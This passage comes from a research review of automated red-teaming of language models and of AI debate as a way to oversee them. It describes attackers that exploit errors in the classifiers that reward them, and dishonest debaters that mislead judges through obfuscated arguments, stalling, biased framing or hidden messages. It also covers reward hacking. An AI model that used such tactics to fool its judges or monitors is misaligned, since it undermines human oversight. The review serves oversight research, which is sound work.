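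In another experiment, Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that elicited toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat. They scored these replies with one of the two classifiers from the correlation check. Most of the replies they printed politely explain that a question makes no sense, as the model's instructions had told it to do. One reply that scored 0.99 explains that cats can't be friends with humans. Some of the explanations are wrong, but few readers would call them toxic.

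The researchers also asked 16 people to elicit toxic replies from the same model. In 100 attempts, nobody got a score above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automation finds failures people overlook. But the attacker was optimized to raise the score rather than to elicit toxic replies, so it may have done better than the people because it found the classifier's errors.

### Classifiers built from the target's own outputs

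An off-the-shelf classifier may not have been trained on text like the target model's. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead trained a classifier on the target's own outputs, to find false statements by text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Two people labelled each of 20,000 sentences from the model as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers added "neither" after seeing how many sentences were vague, obscure or matters of opinion.

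They then trained classifiers on these labels and used the classifiers to reward an attacker. For comparison, they rewarded a second attacker with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing set of claims labelled only true or false.

| Source of the labels | Ordinary outputs classified as false | Elicited outputs classified as false | What the attacker elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Mostly toxic or violent text that made no true or false claim |
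| The target's own outputs | 30% | 74% | Mostly political text resembling misinformation |

People had labelled only 22 per cent of the ordinary outputs as false, so the CREAK classifiers were already inaccurate before any attack. They also had to label every sentence true or false, and the attacker got its reward from text that was neither.

The evidence for the custom classifiers is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody labelled the text that the attacker elicited, so the 74 per cent is only the share that the classifiers themselves labelled false. On held-out sentences, they correctly classified 44 per cent of the false ones and 19 per cent of those labelled "neither". If they were equally accurate on all 20,000 sentences, only about a third of the sentences they labelled false were false. Casper and colleagues argue that a suitable reward matters more than accuracy, and their examples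 look more relevant than those from the CREAK attacker, but many are garbled.

Labels from ChatGPT were a poor substitute for human ones. ChatGPT agreed with people on 54 per cent of the sentences, and an attacker trained with its labels elicited text with no apparent tendency to be false. The two human labellers agreed with each other on only about 60 per cent, so the task was hard for people too.

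These experiments also needed a diversity bonus. Without it, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. The CREAK attacker had the same bonus but still exploited its classifiers.

### Retraining the target or the classifier

*Active Attacks* retrains the target during red-teaming but never the classifier. After each round, the target is trained to refuse the prompts found, and a new attacker starts from scratch. Prompts that used to elicit harm stop earning a reward, so the new attacker has to find others. But if the classifier scores a refusal as harmful, training the target to refuse won't remove the reward. Each round may therefore reduce the real failures but leave the classifier's errors in place, so that a smaller share of the prompts found later elicit real harm.

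*Active Attacks* used Llama Guard 2 both to compute the rewards and to measure the main results. According to this classifier, the paper's prompts succeeded 31 per cent of the time against a target trained to resist an earlier method, while the earlier method's prompts succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against a target trained to resist *Active Attacks*. No person checked whether the replies were harmful.

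One experiment replaced Llama Guard 2 with another classifier, HarmAug-Guard. The reported success rate was 87.35 ± 0.15 per cent, the same as in a test with the original classifier, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Even if both figures are correct, the experiment shows only that the attacker can score highly with either classifier. To test whether the attacker exploits a classifier's errors, the researchers would have to train the attacker with one classifier and have people, or a very different classifier, judge the same replies.

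Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrain the classifier as well in *TriPlay-RL*, where the attacker, target and classifier take turns learning. The classifier sorts replies into three groups: harmful, simple refusal, and safe and helpful. Giving refusals their own group directly addresses the error in the 2024 example. Several other models judge the replies that the attacker elicited, and their majority verdicts become the classifier's new training labels.

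After this training, the classifier's accuracy on 3,000 test replies rose from 48.2 to 56.2 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter version, from 54.9 to 64.3 per cent for the 8-billion version, and from 97.0 to 98.2 per cent for the 14-billion version. The smallest version was still wrong almost half of the time. The test was probably easier than the classifier's real task, because the researchers kept only replies on which two automatic labelling methods agreed. They also took the replies from standard benchmarks rather than from their own attacker.

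The final tests provide better evidence because GPT-5.2 judged the attacks. By its judgments, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22 to 68 per cent, so the attacker had probably learned more than how to fool its own classifier. But Tan and colleagues didn't compare this with a run in which the classifier stayed fixed, so it is unknown how much retraining the classifier contributed. They also warn that the loop could amplify the classifier's errors. A majority vote would not correct an error that most of the voting models share.

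Their tests of diversity are more informative. On a scale where higher means more varied, the full method scored 0.588. It scored 0.514 without the penalty for repetition, 0.156 when the target and classifier stayed fixed, and 0.004 without either safeguard. Changing the target and classifier during training therefore did more to prevent repetition than the penalty did. Without either safeguard, the attacker succeeded 98 per cent of the time against one weak model but 0.2 per cent of the time against a stronger one.

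### What human labels show about judges

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on the same replies. One researcher labelled 1,040 of the replies and judged 48 to be successful attacks. The attack was not trained on any of the evaluators' scores. The last column of the table shows what share of flagged replies would actually be harmful if the evaluators' error rates stayed the same but only one reply in 1,000 were harmful.

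| Evaluator | Finds | Real finds | Share that are real | Share at one harmful reply in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 0.6% |

Most of OpenAI Moderation's false finds were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier had the highest share of real finds but missed 21 of the 48 successes. The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable than Llama-3, OpenAI Moderation made it look less vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

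Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. For example, a fake news story that nobody would believe may follow a harmful instruction without being able to hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues found that only 5 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed had developed their own definition of harm. Of the evaluators, a GPT-4o judge that used explicit criteria and answered yes or no came closest to the human labels.

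*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined four models' replies to five kinds of attack. An automatic judge flagged replies as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so the judge was right about roughly 22 per cent of them. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also notes that fewer replies received the more severe human ratings, which fits the lower figure for harmful ones. That percentage depends on the researchers' mix of attacks and models.

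The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these replies, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. All of the replies had already fooled or convinced one judge, so this result applies to the kind of reply that an attacker rewarded by a judge is likely to produce, not to ordinary conversations.

An attack can exploit a judge's errors without training a model. One of the five attacks generates up to 10,000 replies to a request and keeps the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, and its errors were independent, 10,000 harmless replies would produce at least one false positive 63 per cent of the time. Another attack uses the judge's score to guide its search, which creates the same incentive to exploit the judge's errors as a reward does in reinforcement learning.

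### Thresholds and human checks

A stricter threshold helps most when the replies come from ordinary prompts. In the example with 100 harmful replies in 100,000, suppose a higher threshold reduces the false-flag rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent and the catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent. The classifier then flags 60 harmful replies and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of flagged replies that are harmful rises from 8 to 38 per cent. But a trained attacker searches for the replies with the highest scores, including the classifier's most confident mistakes. A threshold of 0.9 would not have removed the polite explanations from Llama-2 that scored between 0.91 and 0.99.

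Thresholds can also discard too many successful attacks. Wan and colleagues tested a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, the same rate as the human labels gave. Counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3 per cent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate reported by a judge by the share of its flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. If the judge reports 60 per cent and people confirm 22 per cent of the flagged replies, the corrected rate is about 13 per cent. Developers need to measure the confirmed share separately for each attack and target, because it is lower for attacks that exploit the judge than for those that don't. They also need to check some unflagged replies, or the correction will omit harmful replies that the judge missed.

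The paper also suggests collecting several flagged replies for each request. This helps when the judge's errors are random, but if the judge misjudges a certain kind of refusal every time, five flagged replies are no better than one. The paper further suggests testing on requests whose replies are easier to judge. That makes the measurements more reliable but leaves out the requests on which judges most need checking.

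People can't reliably check every reply either. Wan and colleagues point out that someone who can tell whether code would work may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

Attacks are easier to judge when success has a visible effect. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counts an attack on an AI agent as successful only if it has a specified effect while the agent runs, so merely reading malicious text doesn't count. The researchers checked equal numbers of successes and failures from two judges and agreed with 94 and 98 per cent of the verdicts. Every error was a false success, so about 12 and 4 per cent of the successes they checked were false. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) used separate success criteria for each kind of attack, and its judge agreed with a person 93 per cent of the time, with 10 false successes and 4 missed ones. Neither audit tested an attacker trained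 on the judge's score, so these error rates could rise if the same judges supplied the reward.

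## Debate and arguments a judge cannot resolve

In red-teaming, neither the attacker nor the target is rewarded for exposing the classifier's mistakes. Debate gives the honest debater a reason to expose the judge's mistakes, because that debater loses if the verdict is wrong. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, training raises each debater's chance of convincing the judge, and developers can afterwards use the answers without running a debate.

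A debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob might answer that an express service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues argue that this exchange is evidence about all the arguments the two could have had, provided each picks the best available reply.

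### What confusion is worth

Debate rewards winning rather than uncertainty, so whether a debater gains from confusing the judge depends on how a clear debate would go. Suppose the debater with the false answer wins 10 per cent of clear debates and half of those that confuse the judge. Confusion then raises that debater's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and lowers the honest debater's by the same amount. If the judge were so easily misled that the false answer won 60 per cent of clear debates, confusion would instead lower the dishonest debater's chance by 10 points.

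The honest debater therefore has as much to gain from clearing up the confusion as the other debater has from causing it. It can keep pace if clearing up the confusion takes similar effort, such as one clarifying statement for each confusing one, but not if it takes ten statements or more computation than either debater has.

The judge also needs something to check. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models debate as "cheap talk", in which debaters can say anything without penalty and their interests differ from the judge's. It proves that the judge cannot guarantee a lower error rate than they would have by ignoring the debate. In theories with more optimistic results, the judge can verify at least one statement.

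### Running out the judge's patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed that the truth can lose even when every statement is true. In their model, each statement reveals one of the world's many features. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. The judge has patience for N statements from each debater, then favours the answer closer to their own final belief. If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal them all, so the truth wins.

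Some questions require one side to show more than the other. Suppose the question is whether ten features are all present. They are, but the judge starts by giving each a 50 per cent chance of being present. Each debater can make five statements. The honest debater reveals five of the ten features, while the other talks about irrelevant features. The judge then gives the true answer a probability of (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

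A debater can also stall by making misleading points that the opponent must use statements to answer. In a debate about a witness's reliability, one side might reveal that the witness was once convicted of perjury, and the other would have to use a statement to reveal that a court overturned the conviction. The conviction alone would badly damage the witness's credibility, though the two facts together leave it unchanged. In a harsher version of the model, each misleading point takes several statements to answer. If it takes two, and each debater has ten statements, the honest debater can answer only five of ten misleading points before the judge gives up.

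Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The test works well when the judge always sides with whoever spoke last. But it would miss the failure in the question about ten features, where the judge ends at 3 per cent whoever speaks first.

A better rule for choosing the winner can help when both sides have enough material to fill their time. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who consults two economists about the minimum wage. One can cite 32 historical cases and the other only 8, but the politician has time to hear just a few from each. The politician could announce a random ranking of all the cases in advance and side with whoever cites the highest-ranked one. If each economist cites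 their highest-ranked case, the economist with 32 wins 80 per cent of the time. This rule assumes that the politician can verify each case and that the side with more cases is right.

### When debaters can find every error

Irving and colleagues showed that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle far harder questions than the judge could alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. They then split that half the same way. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. In principle, debates like this can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

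The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step of a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, which takes

log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits.

For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The paper gives about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. If the number of steps were the cube of the input's length, the formula would give about 63 bits.

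In these results, Bob alone has to find the error, however difficult that is. *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes that he has unlimited computing power and leaves open what happens when he doesn't.

### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, with human judges. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

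They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These work as follows:

1. The dishonest debater divides the case for a false answer into 100 subclaims, which must all be true for the answer to follow. One of them is false.
2. Both debaters know that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which subclaim is false.
3. The honest debater has to dispute one subclaim. A random choice finds the false one 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees the honest debater attack a true statement, and the dishonest debater wins.
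4. If the subclaims are too complex to judge, the dishonest debater divides the chosen one into 100 more. The chance of reaching the error by random choices falls to one in 10,000.

The honest debater could truthfully reply that each subclaim is probably true but one of them must be false. However, a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument for a true answer. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct. If the judge accepts such arguments, some false answers will be accepted, but rejecting them all would also mean rejecting many true answers that have only long arguments. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because the judge would have to check 90 of the 100 steps to catch 90 per cent of the flawed arguments.

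Requiring the judge to find every step highly probable doesn't solve the problem either. If a judge is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 per cent. In honest arguments about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about subclaims, a requirement they considered unreasonable.

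For example, a fast test shows that the large number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains no factors. To know which assertion to dispute, the honest debater would have to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists. An obfuscated argument works only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that failing to find a flaw in it is similarly weak evidence that it has none. The debater is more likely to fail at this when its reason is an intuition built from many past problems, and it can't turn that intuition into steps a layperson could follow.

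A dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could do this for every physics question the two were studying. They give worked examples but no measured success rate, so it's unclear how often AI debaters would find the strategy.

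In some versions of debate, a debater who can't identify a flaw loses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) observes that obfuscation then lets a dishonest debater force a draw, which is the 50 per cent in the example above.

One solution is to require the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols of this kind, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat an opponent with no such limit. But a programmer debating the quality of some code, for instance, would have to document how every part works before anyone had questioned it. Debate then loses much of its appeal, because it no longer examines only the few parts in dispute.

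### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the step-by-step division but no longer asks the honest opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. To win, Alice has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

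Everyone agrees beforehand on the number of rounds, d, on a limit ρ for how fragile arguments may be, and on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A random draw picks yes or no according to Bob's probability. Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
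3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability to each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities. The agreed rule turns it into a result for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
6. Alice receives a payment for any inconsistency she predicted, and picks one subclaim as the next claim. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for d rounds.
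7. In the end, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the last subclaim is too low or too high, and the human judge decides whether that subclaim is true.

The payment in step 6 is

(1/ρ^k) × s × (result − Bob's probability for the claim),

where s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number k counts down from d to 1, so the payments grow by a factor of ρ each round. The final payment is s × (judge's decision − Bob's probability). Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

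Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the answer a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely. Each subclaim then has a 99 per cent chance of being true, but the chance that all of them are true is zero, so Bob's probabilities are consistent and Alice earns nothing in step 6. She can pick a subclaim and say that 99 per cent is too low, but she then has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.99. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

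### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob could use the same answers dishonestly against a true argument. Whether this works depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim from its correct value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the changes are coordinated.

If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies support it. If only 50 do, one error is enough. The table compares these cases with a proof that needs all of its 100 steps.

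| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Smallest ρ | Largest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1 per cent chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 | 3.9% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| All 100 steps must be true | 1 | 100 | 100% |

The last figure is 100 per cent because the errors can be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong. This definition corrects the one in the 2025 preprint, which defined stability through conditional probabilities and so had an error in its main theorem.

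The payoffs show why stability matters. With ρ = 4 and a single round of division, Alice's initial reward is worth at most 1/16, or 0.0625. The table shows her average payoff when she plays as well as her knowledge allows.

| Alice's answer and argument | Bob's strategy | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| True, 66 of 99 studies | Honest | 0.0625 |
| True, 66 of 99 studies | Gives the true answer only 20 per cent | At least 0.21 |
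| True, all 100 steps needed | Says that one unknown step is false | 0.01 |
| False, all 100 steps needed | Says that one unknown step is false | 0 |

In the second row, Bob can't hide his error. If his probabilities for the studies are honest, they contradict his 20 per cent, and Alice earns ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2 for the inconsistency. If he makes them consistent with 20 per cent, stability means at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more. Alice picks that study, and the judge's decision earns her at least 0.2. She also gets a small amount from the initial draw.

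In the third row, Bob spreads his error across so many steps that Alice can expose only a hundredth of it. A true but fragile argument therefore earns almost as little as a false one.

### What the guarantees cover

Completeness guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average payoff. Suppose that on all but a share γ of questions, she can answer the question and every subclaim that might come up, and that on all but a share γ, her arguments are ρ-stable. Then on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

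Soundness limits a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is an allowance for error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. This holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable. If η is small enough, an Alice who answers 80 per cent of questions correctly can earn only slightly more than 80 per cent of what an honest Alice can guarantee.

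Soundness limits the average payoff over many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. Bob's computation also grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The examples with 99 or 100 subclaims are manageable only because Bob's probabilities are so simple. In general, Alice would have to divide her argument into small groups of subclaims over several rounds, but more rounds shrink the rewards. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the payoff for honesty is only 1/4,096, and η has to be even smaller.

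Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists, but their method for constructing him requires knowing the right answers. Whether ordinary training would produce him is still unknown. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her.

Alice needs only one stable argument for each true claim, but for some true claims she may not be able to find one. The clearest candidates are claims that depend on a mathematical proof, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Others are claims close to a threshold, such as a majority of 50 studies out of 99, and conclusions that rest on a long chain of necessary steps. If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects the claim even if both debaters know that it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts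 of an argument with a program such as Lean and leaving the rest to debate.

### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced this exchange of probabilities with a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then checks whether the argument is more fragile than the agreed limit, ρ. If it is, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the agreed depth, the judge decides the last subclaim.

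This stops a dishonest Alice from forcing a draw with an argument of 100 necessary steps, because such an argument now loses whether or not Bob knows where the error is. If she instead says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 26 per cent chance of finding an error by picking one of them at random.

With d levels of division, the chance of catching a false answer in a single debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this minimum is one in 1,024, so about 2,400 debates would give a 90 per cent chance of catching it. That is a lot of debates, but checking every subclaim through five levels would take about 9.5 billion judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims.

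The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees Alice's honesty only on most questions, and only if Bob has adapted to her. In the new protocol, Bob no longer has to estimate whether any subclaim is true.

The protocol doesn't help with true claims that have only fragile arguments, and Li and colleagues prove that no similar protocol could do so with few human judgements. If a method can get information about human judgements only by querying them, it needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ, even when Bob is honest and the method has access to the whole argument. The proof assumes that the final subclaims are all different. A protocol that did better would need more information about how those judgements relate to one another.

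*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover who has to convince the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of its methods works for calculations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements they rely on are wrong. This requirement is a special case of stability, so fragile arguments are a problem even with a single prover.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information unrelated to the question, so a judge who reaches the correct verdict may also have taken something else from the debate.

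The protocols that divide an argument into subclaims also assume the judge decides the last one correctly. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of small claim, a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards it, and an honest Bob who gives accurate probabilities will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves unsolved.

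## Experiments on debaters and mistaken judges

The guarantees for debate don't establish how often real judges decide correctly. Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In the usual version, the adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. This resembles training a model on human approval, where the model earns rewards for convincing people and nobody argues the other side.

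### Early experiments with hidden texts

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Their questions were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short, software-verified quotes. The participants, most of them from a university debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

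Judges chose the correct answer from two options in 84 per cent of the debates and 74 per cent of the sessions with a single adviser (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, which did not differ significantly. GPT-4 quoted less evidence than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem. They examined every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and considered only one of them (4 per cent) hard for an attentive judge to follow. In 46 per cent, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 per cent the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

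The task makes it hard to use an obfuscated argument, one whose error neither debater can locate. Both debaters have the whole story, and the researchers used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. If a dishonest debater misrepresents the story, the honest one can usually quote a passage that contradicts the claim, and the judge knows that the quote is real. A long derivation in physics may contain no single sentence that would settle the dispute.

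In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also hid the text from judges, but used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it, and weaker AI judges 76 and 48 per cent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained a model to win such debates against copies of itself. This raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

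According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers calibrated their judge first because an AI judge in earlier work had believed the single adviser about 90 per cent of the time. If the adviser is right half the time, such a judge is also right half the time, which makes debate look good by comparison.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where weaker AI judges could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from showing judges evidence they lacked, rather than from helping them check an argument.

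### Hard questions without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions about little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges weren't experts in the subject, and there was no hidden text for them to ask about. Each judge answered before and after the debate.

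Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Accuracy in the single-adviser group did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. However, the debate group started 10 points behind and finished 9 points ahead, and with only 80 to 90 judges in each group, a final gap of that size could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs than that it works better than a single adviser.

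*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Human accuracy rose by 6.9 per cent with debate and fell by 1.3 per cent with a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
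| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were significant. Most of the judges already answered the great majority of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy than to lower it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for such differences. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the problem and the full exchange but not the tests or the correct answer. For comparison, a single adviser defended its own solution, which is a fairer test than making it argue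 for a wrong answer half of the time.

The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised it by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

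This critic was free to agree with the solution, so the study tests whether a second opinion helps the judge, not whether a debater rewarded for winning would mislead the judge. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of a post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and the researchers agreed that their format wasn't adversarial.

### Changing how an argument is presented

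Debaters can mislead a judge without saying anything false. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had access to the story and were told not to invent evidence. The human judges read only the debate.

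For each story, the researchers first generated a plain debate, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known bias, keeping the opening statements and the other side's turns unchanged. The four biases were giving too much weight to early information (anchoring), overlooking faulty reasoning, trusting technical language, and preferring longer arguments. Each manipulation appeared equally often on the truthful and the false side, so the researchers could separate its effect from the advantage of being right. They made two versions for each combination of story, bias and side, which gave 64 manipulated debates in addition to the 4 plain ones.

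The design held the content nearly constant, but the anchoring manipulation changed where some information appeared, and the longer arguments included an extra supporting reason.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, manipulation moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). A side that won half of its debates without manipulation would win about 59 per cent when it used manipulation and about 41 per cent when its opponent did. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant on its own, and the study was too small to rank them.

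The average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary change in style, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six AI judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The opponent also couldn't respond to the manipulation, because its turns came from the plain debate. Reusing those turns makes the comparison cleaner but removes the defence that debate relies on. An opponent able to reply might have pointed out the faulty reasoning or explained the technical terms.

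Only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the side that used manipulation. Those judges chose that side 48 per cent of the time, while the other judges chose it 63 per cent of the time. But judges were asked about this after they gave their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order may matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier than the other two.

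The researchers told the debaters which style to use, so the study can't show whether training would produce these styles. It does show that training on these verdicts would reward them, because a debater would win more often by using them whether or not its answer was true. The effects might cancel out if both sides learned the same style, but Liu and colleagues varied only one side's style at a time. They also didn't test a single adviser with no opponent. The same styles might mislead people more in that setting, in which case debate would still be an improvement over a single adviser.

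### Training debaters against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters for much longer, on hard mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed during training. It received the problem, the written solution and the critique, but not the model's private reasoning or the correct answer. In the comparison condition, it received no critique.

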